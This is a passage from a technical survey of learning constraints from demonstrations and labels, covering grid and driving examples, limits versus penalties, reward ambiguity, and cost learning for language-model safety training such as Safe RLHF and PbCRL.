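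The program then recalculates the probabilities and looks for another constraint. It stops when the best remaining candidate would improve the fit by less than a set threshold. At the threshold Scobee and Sastry used for their main results, a new constraint has to remove about 9.5% of the remaining probability. The top cell now accounts for 9.8%, so the program would forbid it too, although the expert avoided it only because it is a detour. The chance that every demonstration misses the top cell is about 35% with ten demonstrations and below 1% with 50. In Scobee and Sastry's tests, false constraints likewise became rarer with more demonstrations and more common with a lower threshold.

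The threshold is necessary because forbidding everything the expert has not done always makes the demonstrations most probable. Without it, the result would resemble the most specific network in constraint acquisition. Scobee and Sastry consider only constraints that forbid a single state, action or feature (a property such as "wet floor"), and add them one at a time. This greedy procedure may miss the best combination, but they prove a limit on how much worse it can do. After three rounds, for example, it has removed at least 70% of the probability that the best three constraints would remove.

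On a 9 × 9 grid with 100 simulated demonstrations, the method found real constraints on a feature, an action and several states, but it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The agent was heading for the bottom-right corner and had almost no reason to make that move, so its absence from the demonstrations was little evidence of a ban. Missing the ban does no harm unless the agent is given a task for which the move is useful.

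They also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. The program learned a reward from people crossing the empty room and then inferred constraints from the paths around the obstacle. It correctly placed an obstacle in the centre, but also marked three free squares as blocked.

### Two players and many tasks

Calculating probabilities in this way becomes difficult for a robot with many joints. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, treat the problem as a game between two programs:

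1. The policy player uses reinforcement learning to find the behaviour that earns the most reward under the current constraint. At the start, this constraint may forbid nothing.
2. The constraint player proposes a new constraint that separates the policy player from the expert as sharply as possible. It chooses the cost function *c* with the largest value of *J*(learner, *c*) − *J*(expert, *c*), where *J* is the average total cost. It counts the learner's behaviour in all earlier rounds, so that old mistakes stay forbidden.
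3. The policy player looks for the best behaviour under the new constraint, and the game continues.

On the small grid, the policy player would first go straight along the bottom. The constraint player would then penalise the bottom cell of the centre column, because the expert never crosses it. The policy player would then have to go through the middle cell, as the expert does.

Kim and colleagues prove that, with enough rounds, at least one of the proposed constraints leads to a policy that gets as much reward as the expert and is almost as safe under the true constraint. This requires the true constraint to be among those the constraint player can choose, just as the target network must lie inside the basis. Even then, the proposed constraint need not be the true one. If two constraints differ only in places the expert never goes, the demonstrations can't be used to tell them apart.

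Suppose a household robot watches several people make toast, and none of them opens the fridge. If the policy player explores at random as well as pursuing reward, it will sometimes open the fridge, and the constraint player will gain by forbidding this. Adding a recording of one of them making a salad would remove this mistaken constraint, because they would open the fridge for the ingredients. A constraint against breaking plates would still fit, because people avoid breaking them in both tasks. Kim and colleagues therefore train one policy for each task but require a single constraint to fit all the tasks.

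They tested this in a simulated maze with a four-legged robot and ten tasks, each with a different combination of start and goal. The robot could pass through the walls, but the experts never did. A constraint learned from one task contained walls that did not exist and would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning ten constraints separately and then combining them also failed. When the program learned one constraint from all ten tasks together, it recovered most of the real maze.

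Identifying a constraint exactly can take far more tasks. In general, Kim and colleagues' proof requires as many different experts as there are combinations of state and action, or 648 for a 9 × 9 grid with eight possible moves. Each expert must also be optimal and have something to gain by breaking the constraint. The weaker goal of being safe on average in new tasks that resemble the old ones requires a number of tasks that grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints.

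### The car and the tree

A constraint can fit every demonstration and still differ from the one the expert had in mind. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a driver who has to cross a forest without hitting a tree.

The driver's rule is "don't hit the tree". The states in which the car is touching the tree break this rule and form the failure set. But a car moving fast and already close to the tree will hit it whatever the driver does. The states from which failure is inevitable, together with the failure set, form the backward reachable tube.

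The size of the tube depends on the brakes. If the car cannot swerve, it needs a distance of *v*² / (2*a*) to stop, where *v* is its speed and *a* is how strongly it brakes:

| Speed | Stopping distance with strong brakes (8 m/s²) | Stopping distance with weak brakes (4 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 6.25 m | 12.5 m |
| 20 m/s | 25 m | 50 m |

A driver with strong brakes who never hits the tree never gets within 25 metres of it while heading for it at 20 metres per second, because from there she could not avoid a crash. Conversely, a driver who stays out of the tube never hits the tree, because the tube includes the collision. "Don't hit the tree" and "stay out of the tube" therefore permit exactly the same drives, so no number of safe drives can distinguish them.

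Qadri and colleagues then show which of the two the game recovers. The policy player begins without a constraint and behaves partly at random, so it visits every state at least occasionally. The expert visits every state outside the tube and none inside it. The constraint player's ideal score for a state is

log(how often the learner visits it / how often the expert visits it)

This score is infinite wherever the expert never goes, so the learned constraint forbids the whole tube. The proof assumes perfect optimisation and demonstrations that cover every safe state. A single task is unlikely to provide that coverage, but many tasks together can come closer.

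To see what happens with less complete data, the researchers simulated a car that had to avoid a round obstacle while a disturbance such as wind pushed it off course. One version could turn and change speed sharply, and the other had less than half as much control. They collected about 200 demonstrations for each version, with different starts and goals, and ran the two-player method for five rounds. They also calculated the true tubes with a numerical solver. The learned constraints resembled the true tubes, and both had a larger forbidden region for the less agile car. The learned constraints contained some errors, which the researchers attribute to gaps in the demonstrations.

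They suggest that earlier studies may have missed this effect because those studies mostly used agile simulated robots. If a robot can stop almost instantly, its tube is hardly larger than the failure set.

The difference matters when someone uses the constraint on another vehicle. If the program learns from a car with weak brakes, it will keep a car with strong brakes 50 metres from the tree at 20 metres per second, although 25 metres would be enough. If it learns from the car with strong brakes instead, the rule will allow the car with weak brakes to be 30 metres from the tree at that speed, when it is already certain to crash. The car with weak brakes will be safe only if its software plans ahead and brakes before the rule applies.

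Qadri and colleagues also expect a constraint learned on a moderately agile vehicle to be too cautious for a less agile one. But this doesn't follow if the first vehicle can do everything the second can. In that case, if the first vehicle can't avoid failure from some state, neither can the second, so forbidding that state removes no safe behaviour.

As a remedy, they propose learning one constraint for each of several vehicles and forbidding only the states that all the constraints forbid. They have not tested this, and its success would be limited by the agility of the most agile vehicle. For the two cars above, it would reduce the forbidden distance to 25 metres but would still forbid more than the tree itself. Learned rewards need similar variety. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that a reward transfers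 to new conditions if the demonstrations come from sufficiently different conditions, and they let the program choose the conditions for the next demonstration.

The tube can be more useful than the failure set for a controller that will stay on the same vehicle, because it gives warning before a crash. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) applies the multi-task method to control barrier functions, which engineers use to keep a machine in a region where it can remain safe.

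### What labelled examples add

A person who answers partial queries can distinguish hitting the tree from being in the tube, the set of states where hitting it has become unavoidable. If the program shows a car 20 metres from the tree at 20 metres per second and asks whether this is acceptable so far, the strictly correct answer is yes, because the car has not hit anything. People who look ahead may still say no, but demonstrations always contain this foresight, because a competent expert avoids states that lead inevitably to a crash as well as the crash itself.

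Learning from labels also requires no assumption about why someone acted as they did. On the small grid, one question would settle whether the bottom cell is forbidden. Learning only from demonstrations requires assuming that the expert wants the shortest route. If she goes through the middle cell because the floor there is smoother, the program will wrongly infer a prohibition from her preference. Labels can also cover actions that would gain the expert nothing, such as the diagonal move that Scobee and Sastry's program missed.

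Experts also leave things undone because they are unable to do them. Scobee and Sastry deliberately count both kinds of limit as constraints. In their example, a car stays below 100 km/h because of the law and accelerates gently because of its engine. The distinction may not matter for a program that will drive the same car, but it does for a more capable machine. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) studies skilled people whose controls force them to move a robot arm slowly and in separate stages. A constraint learner could conclude from their demonstrations that fast, smooth movements are forbidden.

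Demonstrations may already exist, and producing them doesn't require anyone to answer thousands of questions. A learner could infer constraints from demonstrations, then ask a few questions to test the doubtful ones.

### Rules that people can read

Many recent programs store the learned constraint in a neural network, which is hard to inspect. *Learning Logic Constraints from Demonstration* (Baert, Leroux and Simoens, 2023) describes a program that extracts a written rule instead. The program trains an agent that ignores constraints, then finds states that this agent visits but the experts rarely do. It treats these as negative examples and learns a logical formula that separates them from the experts' states. In a simple navigation task, it produced the rule that positions with *x* < 10.9 and *y* > 7.6 are forbidden.

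They measured accuracy by dividing the area that the learned and true regions share by the area that they cover together. A perfect rule would score 1, and this one scored 0.86. The researchers then added demonstrations from agents that ignored the constraint:

| Share of demonstrations that ignore the constraint | Learned rule for forbidden positions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | *x* < 10.9 and *y* > 7.6 | 0.86 |
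| 10% | *x* < 11 and *y* > 6.2 | 0.81 |
| 20% | *x* < 10 and *y* > 4.4 | 0.67 |
| 30% | *x* < 10 and *y* > 13.8 | 0.40 |

Baert and colleagues describe the method as effective up to 20%, although at that level the rule forbids a good deal more than it should. Scobee and Sastry's method tolerates no violations, because a single demonstration that breaks a constraint removes that constraint from the candidates. A designer can at least see which boundary has moved when the rule is written out.

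*ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) adapts the two-player game to rules about the order of events, written in temporal logic with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". The constraint player starts with many simple formulas and repeatedly combines and alters them. It favours short formulas that every demonstration satisfies and that the policy player's earlier behaviour violates.

In one task, the true rule was to stay more than 0.2 units from red areas at all times and more than 0.25 from blue areas until the agent came within 0.08 of a green one. From 20 demonstrations, the program learned a similar formula with distances of 0.205, 0.267 and 0.081. Of 1,000 routes that obeyed the learned formula, only 1.3% broke the true rule. When the true rule was to visit red, green and blue in that order, 18.5% of the routes that obeyed the learned formula broke it.

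The formulas also carried over to new surroundings better than the alternatives. In three of the four test tasks, every competing method broke the true rule in more than 85% of trials. In a task where a robot inserts a peg into a tilted hole, Cho and colleagues' method still broke the rule in 63% of trials, though mostly by small amounts. They attribute this partly to the reinforcement learner, which can gain reward through small violations even when the formula is right. After four hours of further training for each new angle, a real robot arm inserted the peg.

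### Weaker assumptions and human demonstrators

Most of these programs need a simulator or a record of unsafe behaviour to find out which higher-reward actions the expert avoided. Zhang, Chou and Chiu's program needs neither. It first uses the demonstrations to learn how the machine moves. It then makes small changes to the expert's actions, predicts the results and keeps the variants that would have earned a higher reward. According to their theorem, an optimal expert would have used these variants if the rules had allowed it, so the program treats them as unsafe examples without anyone having to carry them out.

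In four mazes, the program scored 0.71 on the same measure of overlap, against 0.43 for an earlier method that also received 200,000 recorded steps from policies that might break the rules. On five simulated robots, the program reduced violations by 35% to 97%. On one four-legged robot, violations fell from 82 to 15 per 1,000 steps. However, the predictions become less reliable further from the demonstrations, and the main version still needs a known reward.

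Another approach does not use the reward. As Kim and colleagues describe it, the program treats all unseen behaviour as unsafe and only combines behaviours that experts have demonstrated. This is cautious, but the program may perform badly on tasks that require new behaviour. Other researchers have relaxed the assumption that all experts obey the same constraints by sorting the demonstrations into groups with different constraints.

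In most of these experiments, the experts were programs that already knew the true constraint. *Learning to Maintain Safety Through Expert Demonstrations in Settings with Unknown Constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) used people, who recorded 40 safe demonstrations with a keyboard for each of four simulated tasks. The table shows two of the tasks. VICRL, an earlier method, estimates a range of possible constraints. SafeQIL, the paper's own method, lowers the value of states that look unlike the demonstrations, without inferring a constraint.

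| | Navigation: reward | Navigation: safety cost | Pressing buttons: reward | Pressing buttons: safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrators | 11.4 | 0 | 14.1 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning without constraints | 24 to 27 | 49 to 61 | 12 to 19 | 299 to 460 |
| VICRL | 21.9 | 63.0 | −14.1 | 34.7 |
| SafeQIL | 5.3 | 34.2 | −3.8 | 70.1 |

VICRL was no safer than unconstrained learning in the navigation task. It was much safer in the button task but failed to complete it. SafeQIL reduced the safety cost in both tasks, but it also earned little reward and remained far less safe than the people it learned from. VICRL did better in a third task, where the only constraint was a boundary. It cut the safety cost from 392 to 5 and earned slightly more reward than the human demonstrators.

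## Constraints and rewards compared

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning keeps the constraints separate from the reward. A designer could instead use the reward alone and subtract points for unwanted behaviour. Both approaches can produce the same behaviour on the original task, but they often produce different behaviour when the task changes.

### A limit and a penalty

Let *R*(*x*) be the reward that a behaviour *x* earns, and let *C*(*x*) be its cost, such as the number of times a robot crosses a flower bed. A constrained agent solves

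maximise *R*(*x*) subject to *C*(*x*) ≤ *d*

where *d* is the limit on the cost. A penalised agent solves

maximise *R*(*x*) − λ*C*(*x*)

where λ is the penalty for each unit of cost.

Suppose two delivery robots would each gain 8 points by crossing the flower bed instead of using the path. The designer limits one robot to zero crossings and penalizes the other 10 points per crossing. Later both robots get a more urgent delivery, for which the shortcut is worth 12 points.

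| Task | Gain from the shortcut | Gain after the penalty | Penalised robot | Constrained robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 | −2 | Uses the path | Uses the path |
| Urgent | 12 | 2 | Crosses the flower bed | Uses the path |

Any penalty above 8 works in the original task, so that task gives the designer no reason to choose 13 over 10.

A penalty can also fail when the permitted route loses value, even if the shortcut is worth no more than before. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a forbidden route earns 10 points and the best permitted route earns 9, so a penalty of 2 is enough to deter the agent. If the permitted route later earns only 7, the agent takes the forbidden one, which still earns 8 after the penalty.

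A penalty of 1,000 would keep the robot off the flower bed in both tasks, but it could make the robot too cautious. If the robot has a 1% chance of skidding off the path onto the flowers, the average penalty for using the path is 10 points, so the robot would accept a detour that loses it 9 points to avoid that risk. *CSPO* (2026) warns that large penalties can cause this kind of excessive caution in deep reinforcement learning.

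A limit of zero would rule out the path altogether. With a limit of 0.02 crossings per trip on average, the robot could use the path, but it could also take the shortcut on about one trip in a hundred.

### When a penalty has the same effect as a limit

For a single task, a suitable penalty can usually reproduce the limit. If the limit is zero and the agent has a finite number of options, the penalty weight λ only has to exceed the largest gain in reward per unit of cost. For a limit on an average, the matching λ is the Lagrange multiplier, the rate at which the best achievable reward would rise if the designer relaxed the limit.

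Many constrained learners find this value automatically by raising λ while the agent exceeds the limit and lowering it when the agent is below the limit. A constrained agent may therefore use a penalty internally, but it calculates a new one for each task. In the flower-bed example, λ would rise above 8 for the original delivery and above 12 for the urgent one.

*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) gives an example where no penalty is enough to enforce a limit. An agent earns nothing for action A and 1 point for action B, and it may choose B at most 75% of the time. If the penalty on B is below 1, the agent always chooses B, and if it is above 1, the agent never does. At a penalty of 1, both actions are equally good, so the agent has no reason to stop at 75%.

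The problem disappears if the agent also earns a bonus for varying its choices, as in many reinforcement learning programs. If B earns 2 points and the agent gets a standard bonus, a penalty of about 0.9 makes it choose B exactly 75% of the time. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a matching penalty exists whenever such a bonus makes the best behaviour unique and some behaviour falls strictly within the limits.

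*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) proves a similar result for a limit on how far the mix of perspectives in a language model's answers may differ from a target mix. Every limit above zero has a corresponding penalty, but making the mix equal the target exactly generally requires a penalty that grows without bound.

Whether a penalty can enforce a limit exactly also depends on its shape. Suppose a van gains 1 point for each extra kilometre per hour, and the speed limit is 30. If the penalty is ρ times the square of the excess speed, the van's best choice is to exceed the limit by 1/(2ρ). It drives at 31 when ρ is 0.5 and at 30.1 when ρ is 5, but no finite ρ brings it to exactly 30. If the penalty is ρ times the excess itself, any ρ above 1 keeps the van at 30. *CSPO* states that smooth penalties typically match the limit only as the coefficient goes to infinity, while some penalties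 with a sharp corner at the limit can match it with a finite coefficient.

So a penalty on the right quantity, with the right shape and size, can usually express the same wish as a limit. The practical difficulty is choosing the size again for each new task. *Position* (2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning, points out that a penalty coefficient has no meaning by itself. In one test, it took five rounds of search to find the coefficient that would keep half of a neural network's connections, whereas the limit "keep 50%" means the same thing for any network.

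Coefficients also depend on how the designer measures cost. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) reports that, in a test on a grid with holes, a lower cost for falling into a hole required a larger coefficient to get similar behaviour.

### The driving study

Lindner and colleagues compared limits and penalties in a driving simulator. The program had to choose a controller for a car from a prepared set. It knew the reward, such as driving at a target speed, but had to learn what a passenger would accept. Their algorithm, Adaptive Constraint Learning (ACOL), works as follows:

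1. From the answers so far, ACOL calculates a range that very probably contains each controller's true cost.
2. It marks a controller acceptable if the whole range is within the limit, and unacceptable if the whole range is above it. The other controllers remain uncertain.
3. It drops any uncertain controller that earns less reward than the best acceptable one.
4. It asks the questions that most reduce its uncertainty about the remaining controllers, then repeats the process until none are uncertain.

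ACOL assumes that the cost is a weighted sum of known features, so an answer about one controller also gives information about others. Let *n* be the number of features and *g* the distance between the limit and the cost of the controller closest to it. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of answers ACOL needs grows no faster than *n*/*g*², and no algorithm can do better in the worst case. Halving *g* can therefore require up to four times as many answers. In a test with artificial data, adding irrelevant features did not increase the number of answers ACOL needed, although simpler methods needed more.

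In the driving study, ACOL needed about 100,000 yes-or-no answers. With narrower ranges, which the proof does not cover, it still chose the right controller after about 1,000. The numbers are high partly because the simulated answers were very noisy. A controller with a cost 0.02 above the limit got a "no" only one percentage point more often than a controller exactly at the limit. Detecting such a small difference reliably takes roughly 10,000 answers.

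Lindner and colleagues then tested what happens when the situation changes. The constraint combined several driving rules, with a weight of 0.8 for getting too close to other cars and 0.05 for leaving the lane, and the weighted total could not exceed 1.

| Scenario | Car with the original penalty | Car with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a target speed | Drives acceptably | Drives acceptably |
| Pull over to the right | Does not pull over, because the penalty is too strong | Pulls over safely |
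| Keep the target speed when three vehicles block the road | Tries to get through the vehicles | Stops before reaching them |

The same penalty was too strong for one new scenario and too weak for the other. Even when the researchers adjusted it for each scenario, the car earned less reward under the smallest penalty that kept it within the limit than under the constrained controller.

One possible reason is that a penalty on total cost can fail to select the best permitted option, whatever the size of the penalty. Suppose three controllers earn 0, 4 and 10 points at costs of 0, 1 and 2, and the cost limit is 1. The second controller is the best permitted one. If the penalty is λ points per unit of cost, the second controller beats the third only if λ is above 6 and beats the first only if λ is below 4, so no value of λ selects it. A penalty of more than 6 points per unit of cost over the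 limit would select it.

The study is good evidence of how well limits and penalties transfer when both use the right rules. The researchers gave both versions the true weights, so they did not test whether rules learned from people would transfer equally well.

### Learning a penalty or learning a constraint

Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared two ways of learning from an expert whose reward is known. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning finds a cost function and treats it as a constraint. Reward correction adds to or subtracts from the known reward in each situation until the expert's behaviour earns the most.

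According to their analysis, reward correction needs fewer samples than constraint inference by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor, the weight an agent gives to a reward one step later. The factor is 100 when γ is 0.9 and 10,000 when γ is 0.99. Constraint inference needs more samples because the program must also estimate which actions would have earned more than the expert's, since a rule must have prevented those actions. However, the analysis compares two upper bounds, so it does not prove that constraint inference always needs more data.

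The extra data helps when the environment changes. Yue and colleagues prove that if the rule is an absolute prohibition, the learned constraint still blocks the forbidden actions shared by the old and new environments. The proof covers only actions that would have earned extra reward in both.

The guarantee fails for limits on average cost, because a change in how the environment works can offset the cost of a forbidden action. Even then, a learned cost function withstands changes in the reward better than a correction does. To show that the agent will perform well in addition to acting safely, Yue and colleagues need further assumptions, including that the two environments work in similar ways.

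An experiment compared reward correction with constraint inference on four small grids where an agent had to reach a goal without entering forbidden squares. In the original grids, the goal was worth 1 point and the agent moved at random 5% of the time. In the new versions, the goal was worth 2, 7, 7 or 15 points, depending on the grid, and the agent moved at random 10% of the time. Reward correction learned faster in the original grids but led to unsafe behaviour in the new ones. With constraint inference, the safety cost in the new grids fell to zero and the reward approached the expert's. The new grids were a hard test for reward correction because a higher reward for the goal can outweigh a fixed penalty.

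Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024) argue in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the more complicated method is often unnecessary. Constraint inference normally searches for a cost function, a multiplier λ and a policy. But a cost of 2 with a multiplier of 5 has the same effect as a cost of 10 with a multiplier of 1. If the program can multiply any cost function by any positive number, it can fix λ at 1 and learn the scale as part of the cost. Hugessen and colleagues prove that the problem then reduces to ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The reduction doesn't apply when the cost function is limited to values between 0 and 1, as in some earlier programs.

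The method was tested on five simulated robots, most of which had to stay out of part of the track. The two measures were the reward each robot earned before its first violation and the share of runs with a violation. Across all five robots, the best version of the method did better than an established constraint learner on all four summary statistics for reward and on three of the four for violations. In further tests with one robot, both methods still kept violations near zero when 20%, 50% or 80% of the demonstrations broke the rule.

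These results do not show that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning is always better. They varied a lot between runs, and the two programs used different reinforcement learning algorithms. Each robot was also tested in the environment where it had learned, so the tests did not include the changes that caused problems for reward correction.

The two papers can both be right, because a program can learn a cost as a penalty and later apply it as a constraint. Hugessen and colleagues recommend this for new tasks, with a new multiplier for each. Liu and colleagues note that finding the new multiplier means solving the constrained problem again, so the simpler method saves effort only during learning. The designer also has to choose a limit. A neural network may assign a small cost, such as 0.01, to a safe state, and a limit of zero would then forbid that state.

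Representing wishes as constraints works well only if the constraints have the right form. In new environments, Cho and colleagues' temporal-logic program outperformed both reward learners, which had extra information about the task, and programs that learn constraints on single moments. Its advantage therefore probably came from its ability to represent sequences.

### What the data cannot distinguish

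Many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. A reward of zero for everything makes every behaviour equally good, so it is consistent with any demonstration. Adding the same number to every reward doesn't change which behaviour is best. Giving a robot points for entering a room and taking them away when it leaves, which is called potential shaping, doesn't change it either, provided the amounts allow for discounting.

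A limit makes the reward harder to identify. Suppose an expert who likes some variety chooses B 75% of the time. If there is no limit, the standard model implies that B is worth about 1.1 points more than A. If the expert may not choose B more than 75% of the time, any difference of 1.1 points or more fits equally well, because the expert would choose B 75% of the time in every case. Without the limit, an expert with a difference of 1.1 would still choose B 75% of the time, but one with a difference of 2 would choose it 88%.

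Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a learned reward works under every limit and under small changes in the environment only if it matches the true reward up to a constant. They tested this on a 36-square grid where two squares were worth 0.5 points each. The expert could spend only about 2% of the time in each of two restricted areas. The table shows how far the learned behaviour fell short of the best possible score after the researchers removed these limits.

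| Method | Program allows rewards only on edge squares | Program allows rewards on any square |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the known limits into account | Less than 0.0001 | 0.0017 |
| Ignores the limits | 0.29 | 0.59 |

When the program ignored the limits, it treated the expert's restraint as part of the reward. A designer who knows some of the rules should therefore state them before fitting a reward to the rest of the behaviour.

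Demonstrations from different environments also help. Villin and colleagues cover every available environment once before their program starts choosing among them. Their guarantee for new environments does not require more data as the number of available environments grows.

Constraints have similar ambiguities. Liu and colleagues describe an agent that takes a detour to its goal. A barrier across the middle explains the detour, but so does the same barrier plus another forbidden area that the agent had no reason to enter. Most programs choose the smallest set of constraints that explains the behaviour, so they can miss real prohibitions, such as the ban on diagonal moves that Scobee and Sastry's program failed to infer.

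Labelled examples leave less ambiguity. Once a constraint acquisition program has converged, all the remaining networks permit the same outcomes, but they can differ if new options appear. Suppose a building has two meeting rooms, and meeting Y may not share a room with X or with Z. X and Z must then be in the same room, so adding the rule "X and Z share a room" to the network changes nothing. If the building gets a third room, that rule starts to forbid arrangements that the person might accept, so the program would have to ask again.

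### Learning the goal and the constraints together

If neither the reward nor the constraints are known, the ambiguities combine. A driver who never takes the motorway may dislike it or may not be allowed to use it. Liu and colleagues describe several methods that learn both parts, each with its own assumptions to narrow down the possibilities:

- Park and colleagues (2019) divide a demonstration into segments. They look for a destination and a set of forbidden states for each one, which makes each part of the problem simpler.
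- Liu and Zhu (2022) look for one reward and one cost function that explain the whole demonstration. For each possible reward, the program finds the best-fitting cost, then adjusts the reward to make the demonstration more probable. The researchers assume that both functions are weighted sums of known features, which ensures that each reward has a single best-fitting cost.
- Jang and colleagues (2023) learn a total reward and, at the same time, split it into a task part and a constraint part. The designer lists the features that belong to the task, such as distance from the goal, and the program uses them to explain as much of the behaviour as possible. It treats the rest as the cost of breaking constraints.

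Jang and colleagues' method depends on the designer's list. If the driver avoids the motorway because of the noise, and noise is not on the list, the program will treat a matter of taste as a constraint. If someone adds the learned cost to the reward for a new task, a large enough reward can outweigh the cost, as with the flower bed.

A system can also learn constraints from comparisons. Papadimitriou and Brown (2024) start with a known reward and ranked groups of demonstrations, then extend the Bradley–Terry model to find the costs that best explain the ranking. A designer can therefore collect the comparisons common in reward inference and still represent part of the result as constraints.

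The split in Lindner and colleagues' driving study is simpler, because the designer writes down the reward and the program learns only the constraint. This split suits tasks whose goal is easy to measure, such as travel time, but whose constraints only people can judge, such as comfort. Another of their examples is designing a biscuit with as few calories as possible that at least 95% of customers like. The manufacturer can calculate the calories from the recipe but has to bake the biscuits to find out whether people like them.

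### Which wishes suit a constraint

Constraints suit requirements that an agent should meet however much it could gain by breaking them. Rewards work better when people want more or less of something and would accept a loss in one respect for a large enough gain in another. Many wishes have elements of both.

| Wish | Suitable form | Problem with the other form |
|---|---|---|
| Never serve food containing the guest's allergen | Constraint | A delicious enough dish could outweigh a penalty |
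| Finish the school day early if possible | Reward | A fixed finishing time could rule out every timetable |
| Keep the risk of a collision very low | Limit on probability | A ban on all risk would stop the car from driving |
| Spend about €1,200 on a holiday | Reward that falls as the price rises, perhaps with an upper limit | A strict limit would reject a much better trip for €1,201 |
| Stay in lane, except to avoid an accident | Constraints with priorities | A strict rule could prevent the car from swerving around a child |

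The holiday example shows the main weakness of hard constraints. A limit of €1,200 makes a trip for €600 and one for €1,199 equally acceptable, but rules out one for €1,201 however good it is. A reward can reflect how the traveller's feelings about the price change gradually.

The lane rule raises a different problem, because sometimes every available option breaks a rule. A constraint solver would then report that there is no solution, which is useful when a person has time to revise the rules but not in a moving car. A car that minimised penalties for breaking rules would always have a best option, but the size of the penalties would determine which rule it broke. If someone has ranked the rules in advance, the car can give up the least important one first, as the business-park scheduler does.

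Limits on averages allow more flexibility, but they can permit outcomes nobody intended. Suppose a delivery company may make no more than one late-night delivery per household per year, on average. It could stay within this limit while delivering to the same few households every night. A separate limit for each household would prevent this.

Keeping a rule as a constraint also makes it easier to see how much reward is lost by following it, because a planner can compare the best plans with and without the rule. In the flower-bed example, the robot could tell the owner that following the rule loses 12 points on the urgent delivery and ask whether to make an exception, whereas the penalised robot would already have crossed the flower bed.

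## Constraint learning for language models

Suppose an office uses an assistant built on a language model to draft its emails, and the developers want to learn which emails the office would refuse to send. A program like QuAcq2 could not start, because nobody has listed the variables, their possible values or the candidate rules.

Text has variables in a narrow sense. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) describes a language model as writing by repeatedly choosing the next token (a word or part of a word) from a finite vocabulary. A 200-token email is then a problem with 200 variables. But the rules people care about don't refer to positions in a text. A writer can break the rule "Do not reveal a client's medical history" in countless wordings. A useful basis would need variables such as the recipient, the subject and the client's consent, and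 someone would have to read each email to fill in their values.

Partial questions don't carry over to text either. FindScope assumes that an example is unacceptable whenever part of it is, but adding words can make an unacceptable passage acceptable. "Reply with your password" is unacceptable in an email to a client, unless the email goes on to say that only fraudsters ask for this.

Researchers have therefore tried several substitutes:

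| What the program learns | Labels it learns from | How the result affects the model |
|---|---|---|
| A cost for each behaviour | Comparisons, plus "safe" or "unsafe" | Training keeps the average cost within a limit |
| Principles in ordinary language | Comparisons | A language model reads and applies them |
| The probability that an action breaks a rule | Good and bad demonstrations | Training subtracts a penalty |
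| Boundaries in the model's internal representations | "Safe" or "unsafe" | Software corrects the model's internal state as it writes |

### Costs learned from comparisons

Safe RLHF, a training method for language models, fits a reward for helpfulness and a separate cost for harm. Training then raises the reward while keeping the average cost within a limit. The cost is fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula to comparisons of which answer is less harmful. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) argues that this formula tends to underestimate risk.

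The formula is designed to rank behaviours correctly, but meeting a limit on average cost also depends on how much worse the bad ones are. Accidents often lead to more accidents, so a few behaviours can have extremely high costs. Suppose a robot makes ten trips and its average cost may not exceed 20. Nine trips cost 10 each and one costs 150, so the average is 24. A model that gives the bad trip a cost of 60 still ranks it last and classifies it as unsafe. But the estimated average is then 15, so the robot appears to be within the limit.

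The researchers' method, PbCRL, uses comparisons between pairs of behaviours and a "safe" or "unsafe" label for each behaviour. It treats a "safe" label as a win against an imaginary behaviour exactly at the limit, which has a cost of zero. For a behaviour with learned cost *C*, the ordinary formula gives

P(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + e^−*C*)

When the label is "unsafe", PbCRL replaces *C* with *C* − δ, where δ is the width of a "dead zone" above the limit. Suppose an unsafe behaviour has a cost of 1. The ordinary formula gives it a 73% chance of being unsafe, so training raises its cost only gently. With δ = 1, the probability is 50%, and training raises the cost almost twice as strongly.

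Li and colleagues tested PbCRL on simulated robots. Each entry in the table gives the true cost, followed by the reward. One program had access to the true costs, and the other three had to learn them.

| Task and cost limit | Knows the true costs | PbCRL | Ordinary Bradley–Terry | Chirra and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal (20) | 20.7; 23.5 | 18.5; 23.4 | 27.0; 24.3 | 8.2; 5.8 |
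| Push an object (35) | 36.2; 4.8 | 34.9; 3.2 | 41.9; 4.1 | 20.1; 1.1 |
| Press buttons (40) | 38.3; 9.0 | 37.5; 8.7 | 50.8; 9.0 | 4.3; −2.0 |

The ordinary formula led to violations in all three tasks, although it stayed just within the limit in a simpler walking task. Chirra and colleagues' method, which labels every state in an unsafe segment as unsafe, was far too cautious.

The theory behind the dead zone shows that it raises the costs of unsafe behaviours, but not that it raises them to the right level. PbCRL assumes that people make no errors in their comparisons and labels, and error-free answers don't reveal how much worse one behaviour is than another. The researchers could see that δ = 1 worked better than 0.1 or 2 because they knew the true costs, but the developers of a language model wouldn't know them. PbCRL also adjusts δ during training until the predicted share of unsafe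 behaviours is right, but this share doesn't measure how unsafe those behaviours are.

The test on language was preliminary and used Llama 3.2 with only one billion parameters. With another language model as the judge, PbCRL had win rates of 82% for harmlessness and 81% for helpfulness, compared with 77% and 79% for Safe RLHF. Even with accurate costs, a model can stay within a limit on average cost and still give a terrible answer. Learned costs can be negative, so nine answers with a cost of −3 would cancel out one with a cost of 27.

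### Principles extracted from comparisons

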